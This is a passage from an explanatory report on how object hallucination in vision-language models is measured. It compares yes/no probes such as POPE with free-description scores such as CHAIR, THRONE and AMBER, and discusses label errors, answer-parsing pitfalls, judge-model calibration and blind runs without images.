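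Kaul and colleagues also reversed the comparison by scoring the models' descriptions only on the kinds of objects that POPE would have asked about. Although the text was the same, the class-wise precision of LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.2%, and the THRONE scores of all 11 models rose by about 11 points on average. A developer could therefore make a model look much better by checking fewer categories.

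### Checking an object and choosing one

In a free description, the model can omit a shape it can't identify or add a plausible object that no tester thought to ask about. POPE covers at most 12 of the 80 categories in each photo, and neither POPE nor THRONE can detect an invented object outside those 80.

Mistakes can therefore appear in one format and not the other. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car, without mentioning a traffic light. Asking whether there was a traffic light prompted the model to say, wrongly, that there was one and that the man was standing near it.

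In descriptions, invented objects tend to come late. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* measured how well an object's position in a caption predicts whether it is invented. If you pick one real object and one invented object at random from a model's captions and guess that the one later in its caption is invented, you will be right about 83% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 74% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and 72% for Gemma-4-E4B. This method uses neither the photo nor the words, yet for some models it does about as well as methods that analyze the model's internal workings.

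One explanation is that the objects already mentioned suggest others, as the broccoli suggested a fork. Another is that models describe large, obvious objects first and small or unclear ones later, so the later ones would be harder to get right even if the earlier text had no influence. We can't distinguish between these explanations from position alone.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, offer some support for the idea that the model relies less on the image when it invents something. They measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image as it wrote each of about 3,000 words for objects in its captions of 500 photos. About 28% of the words with the least attention to the image named invented objects, compared with 9% to 12% of words with more attention. This is also a correlation,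 and an object missing from the photo gives the model less to attend to in the first place.

A yes/no probe avoids most of this because the answer is usually one word and the model has written nothing before it. A good POPE score is therefore little evidence of how the model behaves five sentences into a description.

### Length and coverage

If mistakes accumulate toward the end of a description, longer descriptions should contain more of them. In *Curing Semantic Drift*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) had three models describe COCO photos with a limit of either 64 or 512 tokens.

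| | CHAIRₛ, 64 tokens | CHAIRₛ, 512 tokens | CHAIRᵢ, 64 tokens | CHAIRᵢ, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.2% | 52.3% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 31.3% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25.5% | 35.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |

CHAIRₛ rises partly because a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to include a false one. CHAIRᵢ would stay the same if every mention were equally likely to be false, so its rise shows that the additional mentions are less accurate. For example, if LLaVA-1.5's longer captions mentioned twice as many objects, about 24% of the added mentions would have to be false to raise CHAIRᵢ from 9.1% to 16.4%.

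Caption length can even reverse a conclusion about which method is better. In the same study, visual contrastive decoding was tested on InstructBLIP. This method is meant to reduce hallucination by comparing the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted one. It reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 31.3% to 27.8% at 64 tokens, but raised it from 56.2% to 62.0% at 512.

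A model can also get a good CHAIR score by saying very little. Li and colleagues asked five models for a "brief description" of each photo. InstructBLIP averaged about eight words and scored 2.5% on CHAIRᵢ, while LLaVA averaged about 91 words and scored 18.8%. When Kaul and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a detailed description, its answers had a median length of 525 characters, and about 29% of the objects they mentioned were false. The 2.5% and 29% figures come from different scoring methods, but the difference is too large for that to be the main reason.

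Small changes in the instruction had a similar effect on LLaVA. Its captions were about 64 words long when it was asked for a "short caption" and about 91 when it was asked for a "brief description", and the share containing an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Evaluators comparing two models on CHAIR should therefore give both the same instruction and check that their answers are of similar length.

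Kaul and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect CHAIR score of zero if it correctly named one object in the entire test and otherwise wrote only "A natural scene". Its descriptions would be useless to a blind person. The remedy is to also report recall, the share of the objects in the photo that the description mentions. THRONE does this, and Jana and colleagues report recall alongside CHAIR. One of the methods they tested, SPIN, reduced Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIRₛ from 46.6% to 31.0%, but recall also fell, from 75.6% to 72.4%, so some of the improvement may have come from mentioning fewer objects.

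In a study by MacLeod and colleagues, cited by Rohrbach and colleagues, some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more, and others preferred captions that were more often correct. The photo app's developer would need to set both a limit on invented objects and a minimum for coverage. Otherwise the easiest way to meet the limit would be to shorten the descriptions.

### Evidence that the two formats agree

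Yes/no answers might not reflect what a model would write, so Li and colleagues compared the answers with the models' captions, object by object. They used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which did not answer "yes" to nearly everything. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034 (93%).

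This is good evidence that the answers and the captions draw on the same information. It is weaker evidence that either is correct, since a model that reports a nonexistent fork in both formats is still consistent. Error rates can also differ between the two formats. InstructBLIP answered "yes" about many absent objects that it would never have mentioned in a caption. Agreement is also easier to achieve on the objects in an eight-word caption than on those in a long description. THRONE's low correlation concerns how models compare with one another, which can differ between formats even if each model is fairly consistent.

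Kaul and colleagues improved both yes/no answers and free descriptions by retraining LLaVA models with an extra task. At the start of each image-based training example, the model lists objects and their approximate positions on a three-by-three grid. The list also includes six objects marked "absent", which the researchers chose because they often appear with the objects that are present. When tested, the model first writes such a list and then answers the question or describes the photo.

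| | Class-wise precision of descriptions | POPE F1 score | POPE-C F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3 | 79.9% | 73.0 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.3 with object lists | 86.2% | 82.8 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.9% | 86.1 | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 with object lists | 86.1% | 86.7 | 73.7 |

Scores improved in both formats, so a model can get better at one without getting worse at the other. A model that recognizes more accurately what is in a photo can use that both to answer questions and to describe the photo. But LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions became 16 points more precise while its POPE score rose by only 0.6, so someone tracking POPE alone would have missed nearly all of the progress. When the retrained version 1.5 answered without first writing a list, its descriptions were still more precise than the original's, at 79.3%, but its POPE score was slightly lower, at 84.8. The training also used COCO's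 own labels, so it probably helped more on COCO photos than it would on others.

### Whether the gap persists

Much of the gap between a model's good yes/no score and its bad descriptions can come from counting single questions in one case and whole captions in the other. Jana and colleagues (2026) reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B, without any correction, answered 85.1% of POPE's questions correctly, yet 47.8% of its detailed captions contained an invented object. Only 13.0% of the objects it mentioned were invented (its CHAIRᵢ score). At that rate, if mistakes are independent, about half of all captions with five objects will contain an invented one. The gap still matters to users, who read whole captions.

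The evidence that the two formats measure different things is stronger when one score improves while the other gets worse. Jana and colleagues observed this with VDD-None, a method that adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with what it would predict without the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VDD-None raised the POPE F1 score from 83.6 to 85.6, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIRₛ) from 47.8% to 56.8%. Recall rose too, so the captions also mentioned more real objects. However, POPE accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5%, so part of the disagreement came from how the yes/no answers were scored. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the same method improved both POPE scores and reduced CHAIRₛ from 46.6% to 41.4%. The researchers' own method improved results in both formats on both models.

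The AMBER benchmark tests both yes/no answers and free descriptions on the same photos. For descriptions, it reports the share of mentioned objects that are invented, the share of annotated objects that are mentioned, the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and how closely the invented objects resemble those that people would be likely to invent. Its yes/no questions cover attributes and relations as well as objects. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran AMBER, POPE and CHAIR on LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO, two recent open models that fill in the words of an answer in several passes instead of writing from left to right.

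| | LLaDA-V | Lumina-DiMOO |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random (COCO) | 83.7% | 75.1% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial (COCO) | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CHAIRₛ, up to 512 tokens | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.3% | 67.4% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 21.1% | 67.5% |
| AMBER, objects covered | 35.4% | 47.3% |

LLaDA-V has a clear lead on the random version of POPE, but the two models are almost level on CHAIR. On AMBER, LLaDA-V scores better in both formats, and by a very wide margin on descriptions, although its descriptions also cover fewer objects. The results of the two description tests differ from each other about as much as either differs from POPE, so evaluators who switch from probes to descriptions still need to choose the description test carefully. The method the researchers were testing, which makes the model choose the most image-dependent words first,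 improved every one of these scores for both models. With only two models, these results can't show how strongly the formats are related.

Newer models also still invent objects when they write freely. The chance-level figures in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* correspond to the share of object mentions that CHAIR classed as invented. That share was 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B. CHAIR's word matching inflates these figures, and newer models may write longer captions, so the small improvement over LLaVA-1.5 is not a reliable measure of progress.

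All of these are small open models, and several date from 2023. Their results show that a model with a good POPE score can still invent many objects when it describes an image, and that a change to a model can improve its results in one format and worsen them in the other. It is an open question whether the same is true of the much stronger commercial models of late 2026.

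## Checking the test's labels, wording and scoring

A test in a suitable format can still give a misleading score if its answer key contains mistakes, if rewording a question changes the model's answer, or if the scoring software misreads that answer. Yan and colleagues ran six hallucination tests on 20 open VLMs from nine model families to find out how common these faults are.

### Four measures of a test's quality

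Three of their four measures are Pearson correlations between two lists of scores, S and S′, for the same models:

r = Cov(S, S′) ÷ (σ_S × σ_S′)

The covariance, Cov, shows how far models that score high in one list also score high in the other, and each σ is the spread of scores within a list. If the scores in one list rise in a straight line with those in the other, r is 1. If there is no such relation, r is 0. The second list can come from three places:

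- *Rerun:* the same questions again with a different random seed.
- *Rewording:* the same questions phrased differently. Yan and colleagues rewrote yes/no questions as negative questions with the opposite answer, and used synonyms for open questions and requests for descriptions.
- *Human judgment:* people who read a sample of the models' replies and mark anything that contradicts the image.

The fourth measure is the share of valid questions, N_valid ÷ N. Reviewers sample N questions and count the number, N_valid, that are clear and correctly labeled.

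| Test | Format | Rerun | Rewording | Valid items | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.84 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.90 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER, description part | Description | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.74 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.76 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal | Open questions | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.79 | 0.7518 |
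| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.88 | 0.7938 |

POPE gives almost the same results when rerun and agrees best with human judgment, but it has the lowest rewording correlation. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. POPE may therefore be no more sensitive to rewording than the two description tests, though it looks more sensitive than MMHal and GAVIE.

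Scores on the description tests depend on the prompt's wording because it affects the length of the reply. When Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average reply from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and the share of invented objects fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

They also built a benchmark, HQH, from 4,000 open questions, after manually removing candidates with unclear wording or wrong answers. It scored 0.9977 when rerun, 0.9856 when reworded and 0.9556 against human judgment. These scores are excellent, but the same team designed both the benchmark and the measures.

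A correlation does not show whether scores fall overall, so an evaluator interested in one model should also check how much rewording changes that model's score.

### Yes-bias and negative questions

The figures in the rewording column are not directly comparable because some come from synonyms, which leave the correct answer unchanged, and others from negations, which reverse it. Yan and colleagues chose negation because it exposes yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. The model Otter answered "yes" to 75.9% of POPE's original questions. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "yes" to 24.1% of the negated versions, but it did so for 80.4%.

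Qwen-VL-7B had the opposite tendency. Its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0% with the negative questions, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 32.5% to 2.1%. On a test where half of the correct answers are "yes", these two figures are enough to recover the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. With accuracy a and a share y of "yes" answers,

h = y + a − 0.5 and f = y − a + 0.5

On the original questions, Qwen-VL-7B therefore said "yes" to about 62% of the objects that were present and 3% of those that were absent. It missed many objects but could clearly distinguish present objects from absent ones. On the negative questions, it said "yes" 2.1% of the time, whether "yes" was the right answer or not. If it had overlooked the negation, it would have given the same answers as on the original questions and scored 20.9%. Instead it answered "no" to nearly everything, which scores about 50%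 on any balanced test.

Yan and colleagues argue that such drops make it unclear whether the original score reflects hallucination or response bias. For Qwen-VL-7B, response bias can't explain the original result, because a model that always says "no" would have scored 50% on the original questions too. The drop is better evidence that the model has trouble with negative questions. These can be awkward even for people, because in English, "No" in reply to "Is there no chair?" may mean that there isn't one.

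Negation also lowers accuracy on questions that aren't answered "yes" or "no". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions such as "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" and gave models two options to choose from, so a tendency to say "yes" had no effect. The average accuracy of 20 VLMs was 29.7 points lower than on the original two-option questions. The best model dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people correctly answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions. One possible cause is too little negation in training, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's training data contain the word "not".

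Understanding negation is therefore a separate skill, and whether it matters depends on the claim. It matters for an app whose users ask "Is there nothing on the stove?", but much less for one that only describes photos. To test whether a POPE score is stable, the evaluator should reword the questions without changing their answers, as in "Does this photo show a chair?", and report results on negative questions separately.

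Yes-bias shows up in the hit rate and false-alarm rate even when no question is negated. It persisted after 2023. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favored "yes" on NaturalBench, a test with paired questions and images. The paper's training method reduced the bias, but the retrained models then said "no" more often than "yes".

A rewording test can also fail unnoticed. In *Auditing the Audit*, a check of text-only safety benchmarks, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that one of their own edits, a change to the labels of the answer options, never reached the prompts used for scoring on two benchmarks. The models got identical questions both times, so their results would have looked perfectly stable. Saving and comparing the exact prompts catches this mistake.

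### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE's answers come from the COCO labels, and the share of valid items suggests that about 16% of its questions are flawed. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) found a similar figure in *RePOPE* by having two people relabel all 500 photos and agree on each answer.

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in all three versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
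| "No", random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Averaged over the three versions, 5.5% of the labels were wrong and another 9% were ambiguous. Some of the wrong "yes" labels came from mistaking one object for another, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Other labels were ambiguous because they depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

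Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both sets of labels. The table shows five of the models.

| | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
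| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

Most of the wrong labels were "yes", so the old answer key favored models that readily answer "yes". Under that key, InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 of 1,500 objects, but many of those answers were correct or defensible. With the corrected labels, it missed about 78 of 1,180.

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the published POPE and RePOPE F1 scores is about 0.0. Part of the reordering comes from a change in the mix of questions. Only 43% of the questions left in RePOPE are about objects that are present, down from half in POPE, which lowers precision most for models with many false alarms. Ranking the models by the average of their hit rate and their rate of correct "no" answers removes this effect and raises the correlation to about 0.5. All 17 models scored within 4.4 F1 points of one another on POPE, so relatively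 few bad labels could reorder them, but bad labels are much less likely to reverse the order of a very good model and a very bad one.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these quick answers are wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those are right and 41 are excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 wrong.

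POPE is not unusual in having wrong labels. In *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts examined questions from 19 benchmarks that three strong models answered wrongly or inconsistently. On POPE, these difficult questions made up 11.9% of the sample, and 55.7% of them had wrong labels. That is 6.6% of the whole sample, close to the 5.5% in RePOPE. *DatBench* (2026), which covers 33 datasets, discarded 42% of the questions in a driving dataset because the labels were wrong or ambiguous, or because the images were too poor for even a person to judge.

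### Using models to find suspect labels

Relabeling a whole benchmark takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which labels to check. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used answers that three models had already given to look for suspect labels in MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. For 17 of these, only two models had given a readable answer.

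These conflicts were most common in questions about fine visual detail, at 14.4%, and least common in math and reasoning, at 4.4% to 6.8%. An early version of the software found only 12 conflicts because it sometimes replaced a model's answer with the one in the answer key.

The models often made the same mistakes, so the 134 unanimous conflicts are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they would be if the mistakes were independent. Three models choosing at random among three incorrect options would all agree only one time in nine. But when two of the models in this study were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of that agreement may come from wrong labels, since models that correctly answer a mislabeled question will seem to share a mistake.

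Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. Adding another strong model to the pool therefore provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

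The 134 questions are therefore only candidates for human review. The expert check of 19 benchmarks gives a rough idea of what a review might find. Experts found faults in 13.5% of MMStar's difficult questions, which made up 54.6% of the sample. Scaled to the full benchmark, that is about 110 faulty questions. About 65 of them would have a wrong label, and the rest would be unclear or have more than one defensible answer. These may not be the same questions as the 134, but it is unlikely that all 134 labels are wrong.

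Agreement among many more models is stronger evidence that a label is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 text questions with up to ten options. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and in six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, all 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, and most of those labels were fine. Reviewing only the questions where the models' answers conflict with the label will also miss wrong labels that match the models' answers.

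### How the software reads an answer

Even when a label is correct, the score can be wrong if the software misreads the model's reply. The usual method for yes/no and multiple-choice tests is string matching, which looks for a particular word or letter. Another method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its first token. Both methods take little computation, but either can score an answer incorrectly.

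Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B replies in two ways. The model's vocabulary has several tokens for each answer, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In this test the model always wrote "Yes" or "No" with a capital and a leading space. A scoring rule that compared only the lowercase tokens without a space counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers to the adversarial questions as "yes". This lowered the model's F1 score from 82.2 to 76.1 and raised its share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76%, so it falsely appeared to have a strong yes-bias.

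String matching gave the right result for that model but failed on InstructBLIP, whose decoded text did not begin with its answer. The software picked up a "yes" from elsewhere in the text, so the model got the same score as one that always says "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak also surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination. Five reported improvements on the adversarial questions smaller than the 6.1 points that the scoring rule alone could produce, and none of the six stated how it extracted answers from the models' replies. The improvements may still be real if each paper scored its models the same way before and after applying its method. An evaluator who keeps the raw replies can check a sample by eye and rescore the replies later.

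A language model that grades replies, often called a judge, can recognize a correct answer even when it is worded unexpectedly. In the MMStar audit, gpt-5-nano answered about 10% of the questions in prose that a judge could interpret but the letter-matching software could not. The two methods disagreed on 229 of gpt-5-nano's answers and on none from the other two models, so the choice of method could have changed how gpt-5-nano compared with them.

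A judge can also check what a model adds to its answer. A search for "yes" would miss a false explanation after that word. On HQH, the model GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the questions, but 42.2% of its replies contained a hallucination.

Questions without answer options need this kind of grading, and scores on them can differ greatly from multiple-choice scores. When *DatBench* removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the models' average accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 40.5%. Guessing explains only part of the drop, because a model that can answer 40.5% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options would get about 55%. The remaining 22 points could come from hints in the options, or from a scorer that marks correct answers wrong because of their wording.

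### How judges err and how to validate them

In MMHal and GAVIE, a judge model (GPT-4o in these tests) rates how badly each reply hallucinates. The scores agree only moderately with human judgments, at 0.75 and 0.79, and vary more between reruns than POPE's. In HQH, the same judge has narrower tasks. It decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. These narrower tasks probably explain much of HQH's better agreement with people, although its questions are also cleaner.

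A model used as a judge may also share the mistakes of the models it grades. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was larger for models from the same company. The judge also marked down models better than itself. A reference answer written by a person should reduce this problem, but a judge can still misapply it.

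The remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts. Overall agreement between them and the judge is a poor guide. If 10% of the replies contain a hallucination, a judge that never reports one will agree with people 90% of the time. The evaluator should instead calculate two rates: s, the share of hallucinated replies that the judge flags, and e, the share of clean replies that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of hallucinated replies, the judge will flag a share

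q = sθ + e(1 − θ), so θ = (q − e) ÷ (s − e)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of the replies from each of two models, and wrongly flags 10% of each model's clean replies. It catches 80% of the first model's hallucinations but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because it is related to the second model. The true hallucination rates are then about 29% and 40%, even though both models got the same score. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating separately for every pair of judge and model.

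The sample also has to be large enough. If people find 100 hallucinated replies from the first model and the judge caught 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for s, the share of hallucinated replies the judge catches, is roughly 71% to 87%. From that uncertainty alone, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 26% to 33%.

The photo app is allowed errors in at most one description in 100, so even a good judge could be too inaccurate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of error-free descriptions would give a perfect app an error rate of 2%. People would have to check every description the judge flags, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors it misses.

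## Running the test without the images

Even with correct labels and accurate scoring, a benchmark does not measure vision if a model can answer its questions from the text alone. Evaluators check for this with a blind run, in which they remove the images and ask the same questions again. Suppose the photo app's model scores 95% on yes/no questions about objects. If its score drops to 55% without the photos, answering the questions clearly requires the photos, but if it still scores 85%, the model can answer most of them from the text alone.

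### The procedure

1. Run the benchmark normally and save every reply.
2. Remove the images, leave the text and settings unchanged, and run it again.
3. Match the two replies to each question by the question's ID.
4. Sort the blind replies into answers, refusals and replies that the software cannot read.
5. Report both accuracies, the number of refusals and the chance level.

As part of their audit of MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues added a blind run to VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing VLMs. They checked that the images had been removed, partly by looking for blind replies that mentioned the missing image.

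Evaluators should count refusals separately because scoring software usually marks them as wrong. In the MMStar audit, 1.1% of Ristretto-3B's blind replies had no readable option letter, compared with 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and 67.5% for gpt-5-nano. Some of those gpt-5-nano replies may not be refusals, since the model sometimes answers in prose even when it has the images.

Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 four-option questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right. Its blind accuracy is 20%, below the 25% expected from chance, even though it is right half the time when it answers. Guessing on the 60 it declined would have raised its accuracy to about 35%. A user would want the model to decline, but declining hides how many questions can be answered from the text alone. Evaluators checking the test should therefore include some models that rarely decline.

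Repeating the blind run helps separate luck from knowledge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-astra on 522 tasks about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model passed 53.6% of the tasks with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, or about 34 tasks per blind attempt. It passed only four tasks on all three blind attempts, and its blind successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, so most of them were probably lucky guesses.

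### Blind scores on six benchmarks

Many established benchmarks do much worse on this check. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Three of the benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA). The prompts stayed the same, so the models were still supposed to answer from an image when none was provided. The one difference in settings was that GPT-5.1 ran at high reasoning effort with images and medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless loops. In spot checks, this made no significant difference to accuracy.

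A mirage, in the researchers' terminology, is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They named their measure after it:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The four models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% across the six benchmarks. The models' average scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

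These ratios include lucky guesses. The version of VQA-RAD that the researchers used consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 75% of them right with the scans, and 50% without them because it guesses at random, has a mirage score of 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text.

To correct for this, suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then

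a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Dividing the blind k by the k with images cancels the 1 − c and gives

chance-corrected share = (blind accuracy − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c)

The corrected share is zero for the coin-flipping model. Asadi and colleagues did not make this correction, but they published enough counts to calculate it for three models. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (47.9%) without images, and 76.0% with them, so the uncorrected ratio is 47.9 ÷ 76.0 = 0.63. Asadi and colleagues used the four-option version, which has a chance level of 25%. Subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected share of 22.9 ÷ 51.0 = 0.45, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.05 in either direction from sampling error alone.

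The table repeats the calculation for the other published counts. MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA have five options per question, so their chance level is 20%. The corrected shares were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

| | Without images | With images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
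| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

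The correction lowers the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still large. Every blind score is well above chance, and each benchmark has more than 1,000 questions, so the scores cannot be due to luck.

The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy always exceeded the gain from the images. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points. The counts come from a later part of the study and may belong to a different run. Either way, Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest blind score and the highest score with images on all three benchmarks. It may have depended more on the images than the other two models did, or refused more often when they were missing.

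### When the corrected share is misleading

The correction can change which benchmarks look suspect. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *Same Reward, Different Skills* to audit Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from several benchmarks.

| | Without images | With images | Chance | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 39.4% | 46.5% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
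| BLINK | 40.9% | 49.3% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMVP | 50.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 26.1% | 55.4% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

MathVerse and BLINK look equally bad before the correction for guessing. The correction shows that the model could answer many of MathVerse's math problems from the text alone but did little better than guessing on BLINK's questions.

The corrected share becomes unstable when a model scores close to chance with the images, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. On another set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, only 2.6 points above chance. Its corrected share was −2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance with the images, so its share was undefined. Evaluators should report both accuracies along with the corrected share.

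Evaluators should also state the chance level they used. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. If the replies are treated as free text, with a chance level of zero, the share of the above-chance score that remains without images is 0.79. With a chance level of 50%, it is −0.26. Even 50% is too low if the answer key is unbalanced, because a model can then beat it by always giving the more common answer.

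### Telling the model that the image is missing

Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. In "mirage mode", the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. In "guess mode", they added that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked the model to make its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the prompts worked equally well and the subjects were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 tries, so the difference is probably real.

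The researchers think the model answers cautiously from obvious clues in the question when it recognizes that the image is missing. When it behaves as if there were an image, they think it describes a plausible one and in doing so draws on patterns it would not otherwise use, including regularities in how the benchmark's questions are written. As evidence that models learn such regularities, they report that Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

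There are simpler explanations. A model told that the image is missing may refuse more often, or hedge between two options, and the software would count both as wrong. It may also answer less carefully when the answer is labeled a guess in the prompt. The added text changed several things at once, because it also included a request for a reason and contradicted an earlier instruction to answer from the image. The comparison covers only one model and one wording.

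An evaluator could separate some of these effects by adding two prompts. One would mention the missing image but ask only for a letter, and the other would ask for a reason without mentioning the image. Counting refusals under each prompt would show how much of the drop is due to refusals.

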